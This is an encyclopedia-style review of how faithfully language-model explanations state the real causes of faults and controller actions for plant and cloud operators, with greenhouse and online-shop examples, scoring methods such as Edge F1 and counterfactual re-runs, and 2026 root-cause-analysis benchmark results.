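# Causal faithfulness of natural-language explanations generated for operators

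## What an explanation to an operator can be faithful to

Causal faithfulness is the degree to which the causes given in an explanation are the actual causes. It matters to operators, the people who are responsible for a running technical system and can act on it, such as control room engineers at a chemical plant or power grid, building managers, and on-call engineers for a cloud service. Operators have long worked from alarm lists and trend charts. Language models, programs that learn from large bodies of text to produce new text, now turn some of that material into sentences about why something broke or why a controller acted. These sentences are easy to read, but they can be wrong about the cause, and a reader cannot always tell.

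### What operators read and why they need causes

Some of these texts are fault diagnoses. Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, had small language models put into words why a sensor reading differed from its expected value. Other texts give the reason for an action or a plan. In *Explainable Post-Disaster Grid Observability Recovery Using Human-Oversight Agentic LLMs* (2026), a power-grid operator can ask a language model why a plan for restoring lost grid sensors gives one zone the largest share of the budget. Still others recommend steps. In *Automating Cause-Effect Specification with Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models* (2026), a model wrote a short text for each listed fault in a process plant, giving the condition that triggers the fault and the action the operator should take.

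Operators read all this to decide what to do. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026), a study of fault handling in a simulated chemical plant, describes the operator's job as interpreting the alarms, finding the likely cause, weighing the available interventions, and acting before the plant reaches a protective shutdown. The right action depends on the cause. A failed pump may require switching to the standby pump, a deteriorating heat exchanger may require lower throughput, and a faulty actuator may require running the process differently.

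An operator needs more than a label. If a tank's level reading suddenly jumps, the level may have changed, the sensor may be failing, or software may have corrupted the value on its way to the screen. The label "Anomaly in tank level" fits all three cases, and an operator who starts draining the tank because of a broken sensor makes matters worse. Klymenko's system therefore gives each verdict its own pair of permitted next checks, and Klymenko argues that an operator needs a reason to check as well as the verdict.

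### Cause, intervention and counterfactual

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a theory of causation that suits operators well, in which causes are "handles or devices for manipulating effects". On this theory, "C causes E" means that changing C would change E or the probability of E. The change to C must be an *intervention*, meaning that it affects E only through C, as in a well-run experiment.

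The condition rules out the common mistake of inferring causation from correlation alone. A greenhouse's records will show that the cooling system tends to run when the air is warm, so someone who knew only the records might suspect that the system warms the air. Switching it on by hand, whatever the weather, would show that it lowers the temperature and that the sun explains the correlation.

A *causal graph* is a drawing of such relations, with arrows from causes to their direct effects. In a graph of a greenhouse, an arrow marked plus runs from sunshine to air temperature, because more sun means warmer air, and an arrow marked minus runs from ventilation to temperature. Faults also spread along the arrows. In the plant that Vyas and Mercangöz simulated, a loss of cooling in a condenser limits how much vapour condenses, the pressure in the column rises, and the high pressure can trip the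 protective system. The operator sees a pressure alarm, but the place to intervene is the condenser cooling, two arrows upstream.

A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would have happened had something been different, such as that the pressure would have stayed normal without the condenser fault. Nobody can observe this directly, because the fault did occur. An engineer can work it out by rerunning the same situation with one thing changed, using a simulator or the controller's own program.

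### Four explanations of one action

*Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) presents a method for explaining controllers and gives a greenhouse example. The air is at 22°C and the upper limit is 25°C. The forecast is for sun, which would warm the air to 28°C in three time steps without cooling. The controller starts cooling now.

The controller cools early because it uses model predictive control. At each step it uses the measured state and the forecast to compute how conditions in the greenhouse would change under different sequences of actions, then picks the best sequence that stays within the limits. It carries out only the first action, then repeats the calculation with fresh measurements. A controller that only reacts would have waited until the air passed 25°C. An operator who sees on the display that the greenhouse is being cooled while it is three degrees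 below its limit may well ask why.

This example leaves out humidity, carbon dioxide and cost, which a real controller also uses. The controller adds the expected warming to the current temperature to predict a peak of 22 + 6 = 28°C, and it cools if the peak is above the limit. If the current temperature were 18°C, or the expected warming were two degrees, the peak would be 24°C and there would be no cooling. There would also be no cooling if the limit were 29°C. The current temperature, the forecast and the limit are therefore all causes of the cooling. Changing the price of electricity would have no effect, because it is not part of the calculation. Running the controller again with one stated cause altered is called a *counterfactual re-run*.

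Suppose the operator receives the explanation "it is too hot". This is false, since 22 is below 25. The operator can see that it is false by looking at the thermometer, but may then conclude that the controller is faulty and switch off cooling that the greenhouse needs.

"Cooling saves energy" is an invented reason. Cooling uses energy, and energy played no part in the choice. This explanation is still harder to dismiss than the previous one, because no instrument on the wall shows that it is false and some controllers do act for economic reasons. Naagarajan and colleagues also studied one such controller, in a building with time-of-use electricity prices. An operator who believed the explanation might postpone the cooling to an hour when saving energy matters less, and the greenhouse would reach 28°C.

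"Sun is forecast" is true, and the forecast is a real cause, but the explanation leaves out the limit. If the crop could stand 29°C for one afternoon, the operator might want to raise the limit and save the cooling, but the explanation doesn't show that this would work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* takes a useful standard from the philosopher James Woodward. A causal explanation answers "what-if-things-had-been-different questions", and it is deeper the more of them it answers. "Sun is forecast" answers what a cloudy day would have changed, but not what a different limit would have changed, and the limit is the one thing in the example that the operator can set.

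The full explanation is: "Forecast sun would bring the greenhouse from 22°C to 28°C in three steps, above the limit of 25°C, so the controller is cooling now." The operator can work out from this that a limit of 29°C would remove the need for cooling and a limit of 27°C would not.

The explanation could include still more detail, about the glass, the leaves and the physics of radiation. Critics of Woodward's standard have objected that it always favours the lowest level of detail, since a more detailed explanation answers more what-if questions. In practice, an explanation for operators should cover what they can change and what they have reason to doubt, and can stop there. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, likewise accepts that a simple explanation is enough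 for some readers and purposes, although it may lack detail needed to describe the process completely. The problem with "sun is forecast" is that it omits information its readers need.

### Faithful to the decision, faithful to the system

So far the forecast has been right. Now suppose clouds move in and the sun adds two degrees instead of six. The greenhouse would have peaked at 24°C without any cooling.

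The full explanation is still *faithful to the decision*, because its stated reasons are the ones that produced the controller's choice. The controller started from 22°C, used a forecast that led to 28°C and compared the result with 25°C. But the explanation is no longer *faithful to the system*, because the sun was not going to bring the air to 28°C. Faithfulness to the system requires the stated causes and links to be those that operate in the greenhouse.

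An explanation can also be true of the greenhouse but wrong about why the controller acts. If the thermometer sticks at 22°C while the air is at 27°C, "It is too hot" is true, but it isn't why the controller acts, because the controller uses only the stuck reading. Naagarajan and colleagues list misleading explanations during sensor faults among the risks of their method.

In one in ten of the simulated incidents in Klymenko's experiment, an operator would have read an accurate report of a wrong decision. Detection programs assigned a cause to each of 260 incidents, and language models then put the results into words. The programs named the wrong cause in 26 incidents. Every explanation of those incidents that passed Klymenko's automatic checks repeated the wrong cause, because the checks were designed to stop the model from changing the programs' verdict.

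Such a report still has some use. An operator who reads that the greenhouse is cooling because sun is forecast can look out of the window and see that the forecast is wrong. The explanation "cooling saves energy" would have left the bad forecast hidden. Phillips and colleagues distinguish *decision accuracy*, whether the system's judgment is correct, from *explanation accuracy*, whether the explanation describes how the system reached that judgment. A good score on one is not evidence of a good score on the other.

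Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that the gap does not close as controllers and diagnostic models improve. They write about scientists who train a model on some phenomenon, explain the model, and take the explanation as knowledge of the phenomenon. Such scientists can test the model's reliability by comparing its predictions with outcomes, and the explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison involves the mechanism of the phenomenon, so even perfect results on both leave open whether the model reproduces that mechanism. It may instead predict well from a correlation. Oh and Jin grant that this is good enough for someone who only wants predictions, but it is not enough for an operator who intends to turn a valve.

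On their account, closing the gap requires independent theory or interventions on the phenomenon. Operators have better access to these than many scientists do, because people designed the plant, its governing equations are often on file, and engineers can run a simulator or carry out a test. Naagarajan and colleagues, for example, could derive the arrows of their greenhouse graph from an existing climate model. This advantage is smallest during a fault, because a leaking pipe or a stuck valve makes the plant depart from its equations.

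### Plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the standard distinction between *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. This section calls the latter faithfulness to the decision. A plausible explanation may not be faithful to anything. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the reader acts on it in good faith.

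Asking people whether an explanation seems right therefore measures its plausibility. People can also work better with an explanation that is not faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg show with an imaginary system that highlights parts of a text as the supposed grounds for its output. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust outputs with nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its output.

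Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement or human-made correct answers. This is sound advice for testing faithfulness to the decision, because a model's errors need explaining as well as its successes. It does not apply to faithfulness to the system. If an engineer has opened the pump and found the broken part, or a researcher has deliberately introduced the fault, the explanation should match that known cause. Their conclusion that faithfulness comes in degrees applies to both kinds, and they think researchers will probably never find a strictly faithful explanation.

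Language models are a particular concern because they are so good at producing plausible text. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) uses the philosopher Peter Lipton's distinction between "lovely" explanations, which are elegant and simple, and "likely" ones, which are probably true. Chacón Sartori thinks training rewards lovely explanations. He instead tests an explanation by whether it correctly predicts what an intervention will do.

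He also found that right explanations and effective actions do not reliably go together. When language models chose settings for a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code, their actions succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were right. When they chose the training settings of machine-learning models, the gap was 30 points in the other direction. The explanations were equally coherent in both cases. Both tasks involve software, and the size of the gap may be quite different in a control room. Vyas and Mercangöz note that an agent in a plant may likewise identify a fault correctly and still recommend an intervention that brings on the shutdown sooner.

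### Narrators and self-explanations

How to check an explanation depends on where the decision came from. A *narrator* is a language model that puts into words a decision or diagnosis made by another program. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) uses the name "Narrator" for a model that receives a fixed card of evidence and a plan for presenting it. In the greenhouse study, a language model only writes up the results of the optimisation and causal analysis. The grid operator's assistant works the same way, with a mathematical optimiser producing the restoration plan.

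A *self-explanation* is a language model's account of its own decision. *SCOPE* (2026) describes an aid for air traffic control that checks whether pilots have repeated their instructions correctly. The same language model detects errors and explains them. The stated advantage is that the explanation stays consistent with the decision.

An explanation given to an operator is not guaranteed to state the true reasons for a model's decision. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that language models have no access to the internal processes that generate their outputs. A model produces its explanation the same way it produces any other text, and being asked for one may alter the decision. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers cannot observe the true reasons directly either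 and have to rely on indirect tests, whose conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

A narrator's explanation can at least be checked against a record, such as the greenhouse controller's log of a 22°C start, a predicted 28°C and a 25°C limit. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that narrators can still over-interpret the material, leave causes out or make them up. A narrator could produce "Cooling saves energy" even from a perfect log. And an explanation that matches the log in every detail will repeat any errors in the forecast.

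Researchers have studied these failures in software and simulated plants where they know the true cause. They have also changed a model's inputs to test whether its stated reasons match its behavior. Experiments with people show how wrong explanations affect their decisions, while reports from working systems offer more limited evidence about everyday use. Other studies test remedies, either giving the language model causes worked out beforehand or checking its text before anyone acts on it.

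## How a causal explanation is scored against a system

To test whether an explanation is faithful to a system, researchers need a record of what caused the system's behavior and a rule for comparing the explanation with that record. The record may be incomplete, and some rules give good scores to explanations that name the wrong cause.

### Where the true cause comes from

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) created failures deliberately so that they would know the cause of each one. Their benchmark is for root cause analysis (RCA), the task of finding the fault that set off a failure and how it spread. They used Train-Ticket, a ticket-booking application made up of 50 services, which are small programs that call one another. In each experiment, they ran the application normally for four minutes, injected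 a fault, such as a network delay or an overloaded processor, and recorded four more minutes. They then reinstalled the whole application so that the fault could not affect the next experiment. The settings of the injected fault give the true cause, meaning the kind of fault and the service it hit.

Many injected faults have no effect that a user would notice. Of 9,152 injections, Fang and colleagues kept only the 1,430 that passed a check for slower responses or more failed requests. This selection suits operators but leaves out subtle faults that someone may also have to explain.

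Other injected faults are too easy to find. When Fang and colleagues examined 737 cases from 11 older datasets, 68 percent had strong symptoms only in the service where the fault was. On seven of the 11 datasets, a crude rule that blames the service with the most alerts ranked the right service first more often than a published method did. A correct answer in such a case is weak evidence that a model can trace a fault. In some scenarios in *Auditable Graph-Guided Root Cause Analysis for Kubernetes Incidents* (2026), the correct answer is the fault-injection tool, which appears in the data given for diagnosis but would not exist in a working system. When the first affected service was counted as the correct answer instead, the method was right in eight of 12 scenarios.

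The settings of an injected fault also give only its source, not its route through the system. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) worked out the routes for 500 of the Train-Ticket cases by comparing records from before and after each fault and using a map of which services call which. Two reviewers then accepted or rejected each route, and they agreed on 97.4 percent of them. But each reviewer accepted about 97 percent of the routes, so two people accepting at random at those rates would have agreed about 94 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.59. In *OpenRCA 2.0*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) reconstruct routes by reasoning forward from the known fault to its effects, so they don't have to infer causes from symptoms.

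A simulator shows more clearly what a fault caused. *MATERO-RCA* (2026), whose test systems include a simulated process with four water tanks, starts from a clean run, inserts a fault, and recalculates the downstream variables and alarms. The fault is the only change, so every difference between the two runs is its effect. But the results are only as good as the simulator's equations, and if those leave out leaks, a leak can never be the true cause in a test.

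For a real failure, experts have to work out the cause afterwards. In *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), three annotators independently read the code change that fixed each bug and mark the smallest piece of old code that contained the bug, ignoring cleanup and added safety checks. A fix is good evidence of the cause because it is an intervention on the system, but developers can fix a problem where it is convenient rather than where it began.

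*A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) combines fault injection with expert judgement. The researchers inject each fault several times, three reliability engineers independently mark the evidence, and a senior engineer settles disagreements. The labels record what an expert should see in the data rather than what the injection command did. This is fairer to a model that has only the data, but the labels omit anything the experts overlook.

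### Components and links

Suppose an online shop's checkout page starts to fail. A faulty disk has slowed the database, which has delayed the order service, and checkout gives up waiting for orders. The true propagation path is disk → database → orders → checkout, with four components and three links. A model's explanation gives these links: disk → database, database → checkout, and orders → checkout.

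Lu and colleagues score such explanations with two numbers. *Node F1* compares the components. If V is the set of components in the explanation and V* the set in the true path, then

Node F1 = 2 × |V ∩ V*| / (|V| + |V*|)

where |V ∩ V*| is the number of components in both sets. All four match here, so Node F1 is 2 × 4 / (4 + 4) = 1.

*Edge F1* does the same for the links, E in the explanation and E* in the true path, and the direction of each link counts:

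Edge F1 = 2 × |E ∩ E*| / (|E| + |E*|)

Two of the explanation's three links, disk → database and orders → checkout, are true. The third, database → checkout, is invented and takes the place of database → orders. Edge F1 is therefore 2 × 2 / (3 + 3) = 0.67.

The wrong link could lead to a wrong decision. Suppose an engineer can switch the order service to a backup copy of the database. This would fix checkout, because the database slows checkout only through the order service. But according to the explanation, the database also slows checkout directly, so checkout would stay slow after the switch. An engineer who believed this might not make the switch.

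Other explanations of the same failure show what the two scores reward:

| Links claimed | Node F1 | Edge F1 |
|---|---|---|
| disk → database → orders → checkout | 1 | 1 |
| disk → database, database → checkout, orders → checkout | 1 | 0.67 |
| disk → database | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| disk → checkout | 0.67 | 0 |
| checkout → orders → database → disk | 1 | 0 |

The explanation in the last row has every arrow backwards but still gets a perfect Node F1, so Node F1 alone cannot show that a model has understood a failure. Edge F1 measures how much of the recorded path an explanation reproduces, not how much of the explanation is true, so a true explanation can score low. "The disk slowed the database" is true, yet it scores lower than the explanation with the invented link. "The faulty disk brought down checkout" is a fair summary, but it scores zero.

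Both scores also require a graph, but operators read sentences. Lu and colleagues had each model report its conclusion as a graph in a fixed format when it finished investigating. A sentence such as "database and order problems slowed checkout" could correspond to several graphs, so a score for the graph may not apply to the text an operator sees.

A model can also guess the right answer. *DataTrace* (2026), which tests diagnoses of faults in data systems, therefore gives one score for whether the answer is correct and another for whether the model inspected the evidence for it.

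### Paths on the system's map

Node F1 and Edge F1 require a known true path, which nobody has during an incident. *Path validity* requires only a map of the system. A path is valid if every link in it is on the map. For *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), Riddell, Riddell and colleagues built such maps by hand from design documents and configuration files. Their maps show services, data stores and machines, with links for calls, data flows and which program runs on which machine. If the shop's checkout never contacts the database directly, database → checkout is invalid, and a program could flag it immediately.

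A valid path can still be untrue, because the map shows every route a fault could take but not which one it took. Say the shop's product catalogue also reads from the faulty disk, and checkout gets its prices from the catalogue. Then disk → catalogue → checkout is a valid path. But if the catalogue had all its prices in memory that day, it worked normally and had no part in the failure.

The scores for path and location can differ greatly. In one test by Riddell and colleagues, the language model Llama 3.3 used tools to explore the map of a demonstration shop. Its first-choice explanation had a valid path in 54 percent of cases and the right location for the fault in 4 percent, so in at least half of the cases it gave a valid path but the wrong location. Newer models may well do better on both, but one score would still not be a substitute for the other.

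Incomplete maps cause the opposite error. Some of the true routes that Lu and colleagues recorded run between services that never call each other but share a physical resource. If a map showed only calls, a correct explanation of a fault that spread along one of these routes would be scored as invalid.

### Removing the cause and running again

The *necessity test* is a counterfactual re-run in which the tester removes the stated cause and sees whether the failure or action disappears.

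To test whether a limit caused a controller's action, Naagarajan and colleagues relax the limit, let the controller solve its problem again, and compare the new action with the old one. The result depends on how far the limit is relaxed. In the greenhouse, where the predicted peak is 28°C, raising the limit to 29°C stops the cooling, so the limit passes the test. A tester who raised it only to 27°C would see no change and wrongly conclude that the limit didn't cause the cooling.

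Naagarajan and colleagues also run the test in reverse, by removing the action and checking whether the system would break the limit. Without cooling, the greenhouse would reach 28°C, so the cooling is necessary for staying within the limit. This is a fact about the greenhouse and does not establish why the controller acted, since a cooler on a fixed timer would also pass the test if it happened to switch on at the right moment.

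The necessity test fails when either of two causes is enough to produce the action. Suppose the forecast also shows humidity rising past its limit, and the controller opens the vents, which lowers both temperature and humidity. If the tester relaxes only the temperature limit, the vents still open because of the humidity, and vice versa. Neither limit passes the test, although each is a good reason to open the vents. The vents stay shut only if the tester relaxes both limits.

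Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, give exact definitions of two kinds of explanation. Their example is a simulated car that crashes on a track with obstacles. A *sufficient explanation* is a set of obstacles that reproduces the crash when no others are on the track. A *necessary explanation* is a set whose removal from the full track changes the outcome. Both sets must be minimal, meaning that no smaller set within them has the same effect.

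In an example from Yaacov and colleagues, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 together are enough to cause the crash, and so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 doesn't prevent the crash, because 1, 5 and 6 remain. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, yet those two alone on the track would not cause it. Yaacov and colleagues conclude that reproducing a failure requires a sufficient explanation, preventing it requires a necessary one, and neither can be deduced from the other. Operators usually want to prevent failures. If a stuck valve and a blocked condenser were each enough to raise the pressure in a column, "the stuck valve was enough to cause this" would be true, but an operator who repaired only the valve would still have high pressure.

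The remedy is to remove causes in combination, but twenty candidate causes already have more than a million combinations. The exact calculation soon becomes impractical, so Yaacov and colleagues use an approximation.

Some causes pass the test too easily. The shop's checkout errors would disappear if it had no customers, but having customers doesn't explain the errors. The result also depends on what counts as the outcome disappearing. Yaacov and colleagues count the outcome as changed when the car no longer fails in the same way, and they distinguish crashes by which obstacle the car hits, so a change that sent the car into a different obstacle would count. An operator would want to know what happened in place of the original failure before treating the change as a fix.

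Repairing the disk, the first cause, does not test the path either, because checkout recovers whichever path the problem took. To test the path, an engineer could leave the database slow and make the order service respond normally, perhaps from stored answers. If checkout recovers, the problem was reaching it through the order service, and the claimed direct link from database to checkout is false.

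### Comparing the wording

Re-runs need a simulator or a test system. For incidents that exist only as written reports, researchers often compare the model's explanation with the one the engineers wrote. Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) did this in *CloudIR-Bench* with 950 public incident reports from five cloud systems. They gave language models the title and a summary of each incident, asked for the cause, and compared the answers with the published causes. Three of their four measures give higher scores for shared words and phrases. The fourth, BERTScore, uses a language model to measure how close the words are in meaning.

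One case Tran and colleagues discuss is an incident on 18 July 2022, when Google's customers could not attach files to support requests for five and a half hours. The cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, the system that distributes requests among servers. The model's answer was a failure in file uploading, likely due to a problem with the "backend service, API, or database". This is wrong and would send an engineer to the wrong place, since the fix included undoing the configuration change. Tran and colleagues report that the answer still scored high.

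A generated explanation can get credit for resembling the reference even when it gets the cause wrong, for two reasons. The two texts share common words such as "file upload" and "users". Descriptions of causes also often have the form "A due to B", where A is what people saw and B is the cause, so a model can get credit for copying A from the summary while getting B wrong. The same happened with the proposed remedy, which included finding the cause and implementing a fix, steps that would apply to almost any incident.

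Tran and colleagues checked 375 answers from three models by hand and found that 99 (26 percent) named the right cause, and only seven of those were precise. The same models' average BERTScores were between 79 and 82 out of 100 on all five sets of reports, so someone who saw only those averages might think the models were usually right. Stronger models are now available, but using them would not fix this problem with BERTScore.

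Word order is the simplest example of the problem. "The disk overloaded the database" and "the database overloaded the disk" contain the same words but identify different causes. A correct explanation can also lose points for unusual wording.

Naagarajan and colleagues' main accuracy score has some of the same weakness. It combines a check of the facts with similarity to answers that people wrote. Their method scored 0.478 out of 1 on the greenhouse, but this does not mean that 48 percent of its explanations named the right cause. Their re-runs of the controller are better evidence of how often the explanations did so.

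### When a simplification becomes an error

Every explanation leaves something out, but scores such as Edge F1 penalise any missing causal link, even one nobody needed. A better test, suggested by Woodward's what-if standard, counts an omission as a harmful error rather than a simplification when it changes the answer to a what-if question about an action the operator could take.

The explanation "A faulty disk brought down checkout" leaves out the database and the order service, which lie on the causal path between the disk and checkout. This does no harm to a technician who can only replace the disk, because the full path and the short explanation both imply that a new disk will restore checkout. An engineer who can also switch the order service to a backup database within a minute could tell from the full path that this would work. With only the short explanation, the engineer has no reason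 to think so and may wait an hour for a new disk. *ProRCA* (2025), which presents a program for tracing the causes of business problems, similarly argues that complete paths show several points at which to intervene, some of them earlier and less disruptive.

To apply the test, an evaluator lists the actions open to the operator and uses the true causal graph or a simulator to work out what each would do. The evaluator then asks what a reader with only the explanation would expect each action to do, and looks for differences. Checks count as actions, so an operator who could look at a second sensor needs to know if the first is unreliable.

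An explanation's score depends on who reads it and when. An on-call engineer at night may only be able to undo the latest change, while the developers can rewrite the code the following week, so an explanation that is complete enough for one may mislead the other. The usefulness of extra detail also depends on the reader. Most readers don't need the serial number of a faulty disk, but the technician who has to pull that disk out of a rack of twelve does.

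The test needs a true causal graph and an accurate list of actions, whereas a score that counts links needs only the graph.

### Incidents with more than one correct account

All this assumes a correct account to compare with. One can object that the score measures agreement with whoever wrote the report, because real incidents often have many causes and people reasonably choose different ones to report. On 27 April 2022, Gmail delivered messages late for about an hour. The report in *CloudIR-Bench* gives the cause as a configuration change that affected how Gmail handles traffic. It also includes a commitment to roll out future changes in stages instead of globally, which suggests that the global rollout was also a cause, at least of the number of people affected. The answer "the change went out everywhere at once" would therefore be reasonable, but it would probably score badly. Tran and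 colleagues acknowledge that their reference causes reflect what engineers chose to document and "may not capture all causal factors".

Several causal explanations can be correct without every explanation being correct. "Without the change, mail would have arrived on time" and "with a staged rollout, fewer people would have noticed" can both be true, but neither makes it true that a broken database stopped the file uploads in July. A scorer can check whether each claim is true and doesn't need to check whether the report's author picked it.

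Some benchmarks, the sets of test cases on which researchers compare models, already allow for more than one correct explanation. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) divides the evidence for each diagnosis into milestones and records alternative ways to complete them. Lu and colleagues accept either service when a case has two true sources, and their true graph can combine several routes. Yaacov and colleagues' definitions allow several necessary and several sufficient explanations of the same crash.

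The reply works best for causes that someone can change before rerunning the system. For example, an engineer can restore an old setting in a test system and watch what happens. Nobody can easily repeat an incident with a more careful review process or a better-rested operator, so the score for such causes still depends on agreement with experts.

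## Diagnoses of cloud failures whose cause is known

Researchers have run far more controlled tests of language models' diagnoses in cloud software than in plants or power grids, because they can easily break software on purpose. The main studies, all from 2026, gave language models data from failures with a labelled cause, usually a deliberately injected fault, and compared each diagnosis with the label.

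In most of these tests the model works as an *agent*. It starts with a description of the symptom, queries the data and uses each result to choose the next query, often dozens of times, before it answers. The data are of three kinds. Metrics are measurements over time, such as the load on a processor. Logs are the timestamped messages that programs write as they run. Traces record the route of each request from service to service and how long each step took.

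### The right service without the right path

In *OpenRCA 2.0*, published in June 2026, Fang and colleagues tested 11 models on 500 failures. They compared each diagnosis with the propagation path they had reconstructed forwards from the injected fault.

On average, the models found the exact set of faulty services in 20.7 percent of cases. They named at least one faulty service in 76.0 percent, and in 61.5 percent they also connected that service to the symptom by a verified path. Fang and colleagues use the term *ungrounded diagnosis* for a diagnosis that names a true cause without such a path.

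The 61.5 percent figure is most naturally read as a share of all cases, like the other two. Lu and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Fang's, cite it that way. On this reading, 14.5 percent of all diagnoses were ungrounded, or about one in five of those that named a true cause. If the figure is a share of only the correct diagnoses, nearly two in five of those were ungrounded. An operator with an ungrounded diagnosis would look for the fault in the right place but could misjudge which other services it threatens or where a temporary fix would stop it.

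The much larger gap, between 20.7 and 76.0 percent, is due more to the number of causes. A diagnosis fails the exact test if it misses one of two faults or adds a service that was only affected by a fault elsewhere. The dataset card *OpenRCA2 v1 (500 cases, 2026-05-02 snapshot)* (2026) describes a version of the test set from the month before the paper. Some failures in that version have more than one injected fault, including one with faults in two services of a hotel-booking application. The longest path in a case has 3.46 services on average, so the models seldom had to reconstruct a long chain.

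In August 2026, Lu and colleagues examined the links more closely by testing nine *frameworks* on 500 failures of the Train-Ticket booking application. A framework is the program around a language model that determines what data the model sees and how it investigates. All nine used Qwen3.5-Plus, and one of them, ThinkDepth.ai, also ran with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, for a total of 5,000 runs.

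With Qwen, the share of runs that named a correct service ranged from 42.6 to 79.6 percent depending on the framework. The three best frameworks were general research and coding tools that let the model keep querying the data based on earlier results. The five designed for root cause analysis did worst, at 42.6 to 53.4 percent. Lu and colleagues attribute the low scores to their fixed procedures and restricted access to the data.

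Even among correct diagnoses, no framework had an average Edge F1, the score for links, above 0.67, which is also the score of the online shop explanation that contained one invented link. The best frameworks had a higher average Node F1, the score for components, of about 0.82. When the diagnosis was wrong, Node F1 was 16 to 43 percent lower and Edge F1 was 43 to 69 percent lower. The models still identified many of the affected services in those runs but linked few of them correctly.

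Edge F1 penalises omitted links as well as false ones, so these scores don't mean that a third of the stated links were false. A model could find a link and still leave it out of its final summary.

### A possible path from the wrong cause

In January 2026, Riddell and colleagues published a study of 48,000 runs in which six models diagnosed failures from two sets. They gave the models ready-made alerts instead of raw data so that low scores would reflect poor reasoning rather than difficulty handling huge files. Each model had to give three hypotheses, each naming a location, a type of fault and a path.

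On the harder set, 148 failures of a demonstration shop with 60 components, Llama 3.3 gave at least one valid path in 73 percent of cases. It identified both the location and the type of the fault correctly in 1.7 percent, compared with 0.4 percent for random guessing. Most of the time, it described possible paths from places where there was no fault.

By contrast, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 had the best result on that set, with 8.8 percent of cases right, but gave a valid path in only 30 percent. A version an eighth of the size was right almost as often, in 8.3 percent of cases, and gave a valid path in 8 percent. The smaller model used the tools for exploring the map in fewer than a quarter of its runs in this setting, and Riddell and colleagues think it had to guess its paths. A path that follows the system's real connections is therefore poor evidence for an operator that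 the diagnosis is right.

The low accuracy is weak evidence about current models, because Riddell and colleagues tested only open models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. They chose open models because companies may want to run one on their own machines for privacy. On the easier set, with 24 components, Llama was right in 31 percent of cases and gave a valid path in the same 73 percent.

### Right answers on incomplete evidence

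A model can also name the right cause without looking at the facts that establish it. The November 2026 version of *Cloud-OpsBench* measures how often this happens. It contains 754 failures of 57 types in two applications. For each failure, the researchers recorded the responses of 12 diagnostic tools, so that every model can investigate the same incident and choose its own queries.

In one failure, a currency conversion service received no requests. The software that connects the application's parts sends requests only to programs with the right labels. Here it required two labels, one naming the service and one marking the program as "production", and the running programs lacked the second. To establish this, an investigator has to see that the service has no working destination, that it requires the production label, and that the programs don't have it. A model that checks only the first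 two facts may still submit the right answer, but it has not ruled out that the labels match and something else is wrong.

GPT-5 gave the right diagnosis in 68 percent of cases on each application, but nearly half of those diagnoses came with incomplete evidence (33.1 percent of all cases on one application and 29.4 percent on the other). The researchers read 100 such runs from GPT-5 and two other models to check whether the models had found good evidence that the benchmark didn't recognise. This was true of five runs. In 73, the model stopped at an error message and never traced it to the faulty setting or component, and in 22 it guessed from evidence that fitted several faults.

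This is weaker evidence of unfaithful explanations than a false path would be. The models submitted only a component and a type of fault, so nobody scored an explanation. Experienced engineers also recognise some faults from one message. But a model asked to explain its answer to an operator would have to omit the facts it hadn't checked or state them without having seen them. The operator also needs to know which setting is wrong to make the repair, and an error message often doesn't identify it.

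Other models gathered the evidence they needed but still got the answer wrong. Qwen3-14B did so in 21.7 percent of cases on one application and 18.1 percent on the other. Asking for more evidence would not help with those failures.

### Untested links, misread data and invented states

Lu and colleagues read all 154 runs in which ThinkDepth.ai misidentified the faulty service, 104 with Qwen and 50 with Sonnet. Two researchers coded each run separately and assigned identical codes to 144 of them. The team identified 12 types of failure, which fall into three families. In the first, the model never gathers the decisive evidence, and in the second it gathers the evidence but misreads it. The third covers general reasoning faults, such as keeping an early guess despite later evidence.

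The table shows the eight failures that occurred in more than a quarter of either model's wrong diagnoses. One diagnosis can contain several.

| Failure | What the model did | Qwen | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untested link | Claimed that one service affected another without checking the requests between them | 68.3% | 54.0% |
| No resource check | Never looked at the processor, memory or state of a specific component | 63.5% | 34.0% |
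| No healthy baseline | Did not compare the data with the time before the failure | 51.9% | 26.0% |
| Misread meaning | Misunderstood which side of a request the data described | 61.5% | 86.0% |
| Silence read as health | Took missing or flat data as a sign that a service was well | 44.2% | 30.0% |
| Loudest signal blamed | Took the most conspicuous anomaly for the cause | 32.7% | 42.0% |
| Invented state | Gave as the cause a condition outside the permitted list | 20.2% | 82.0% |
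| Early guess kept | Held to its first hypothesis against later evidence | 34.6% | 28.0% |

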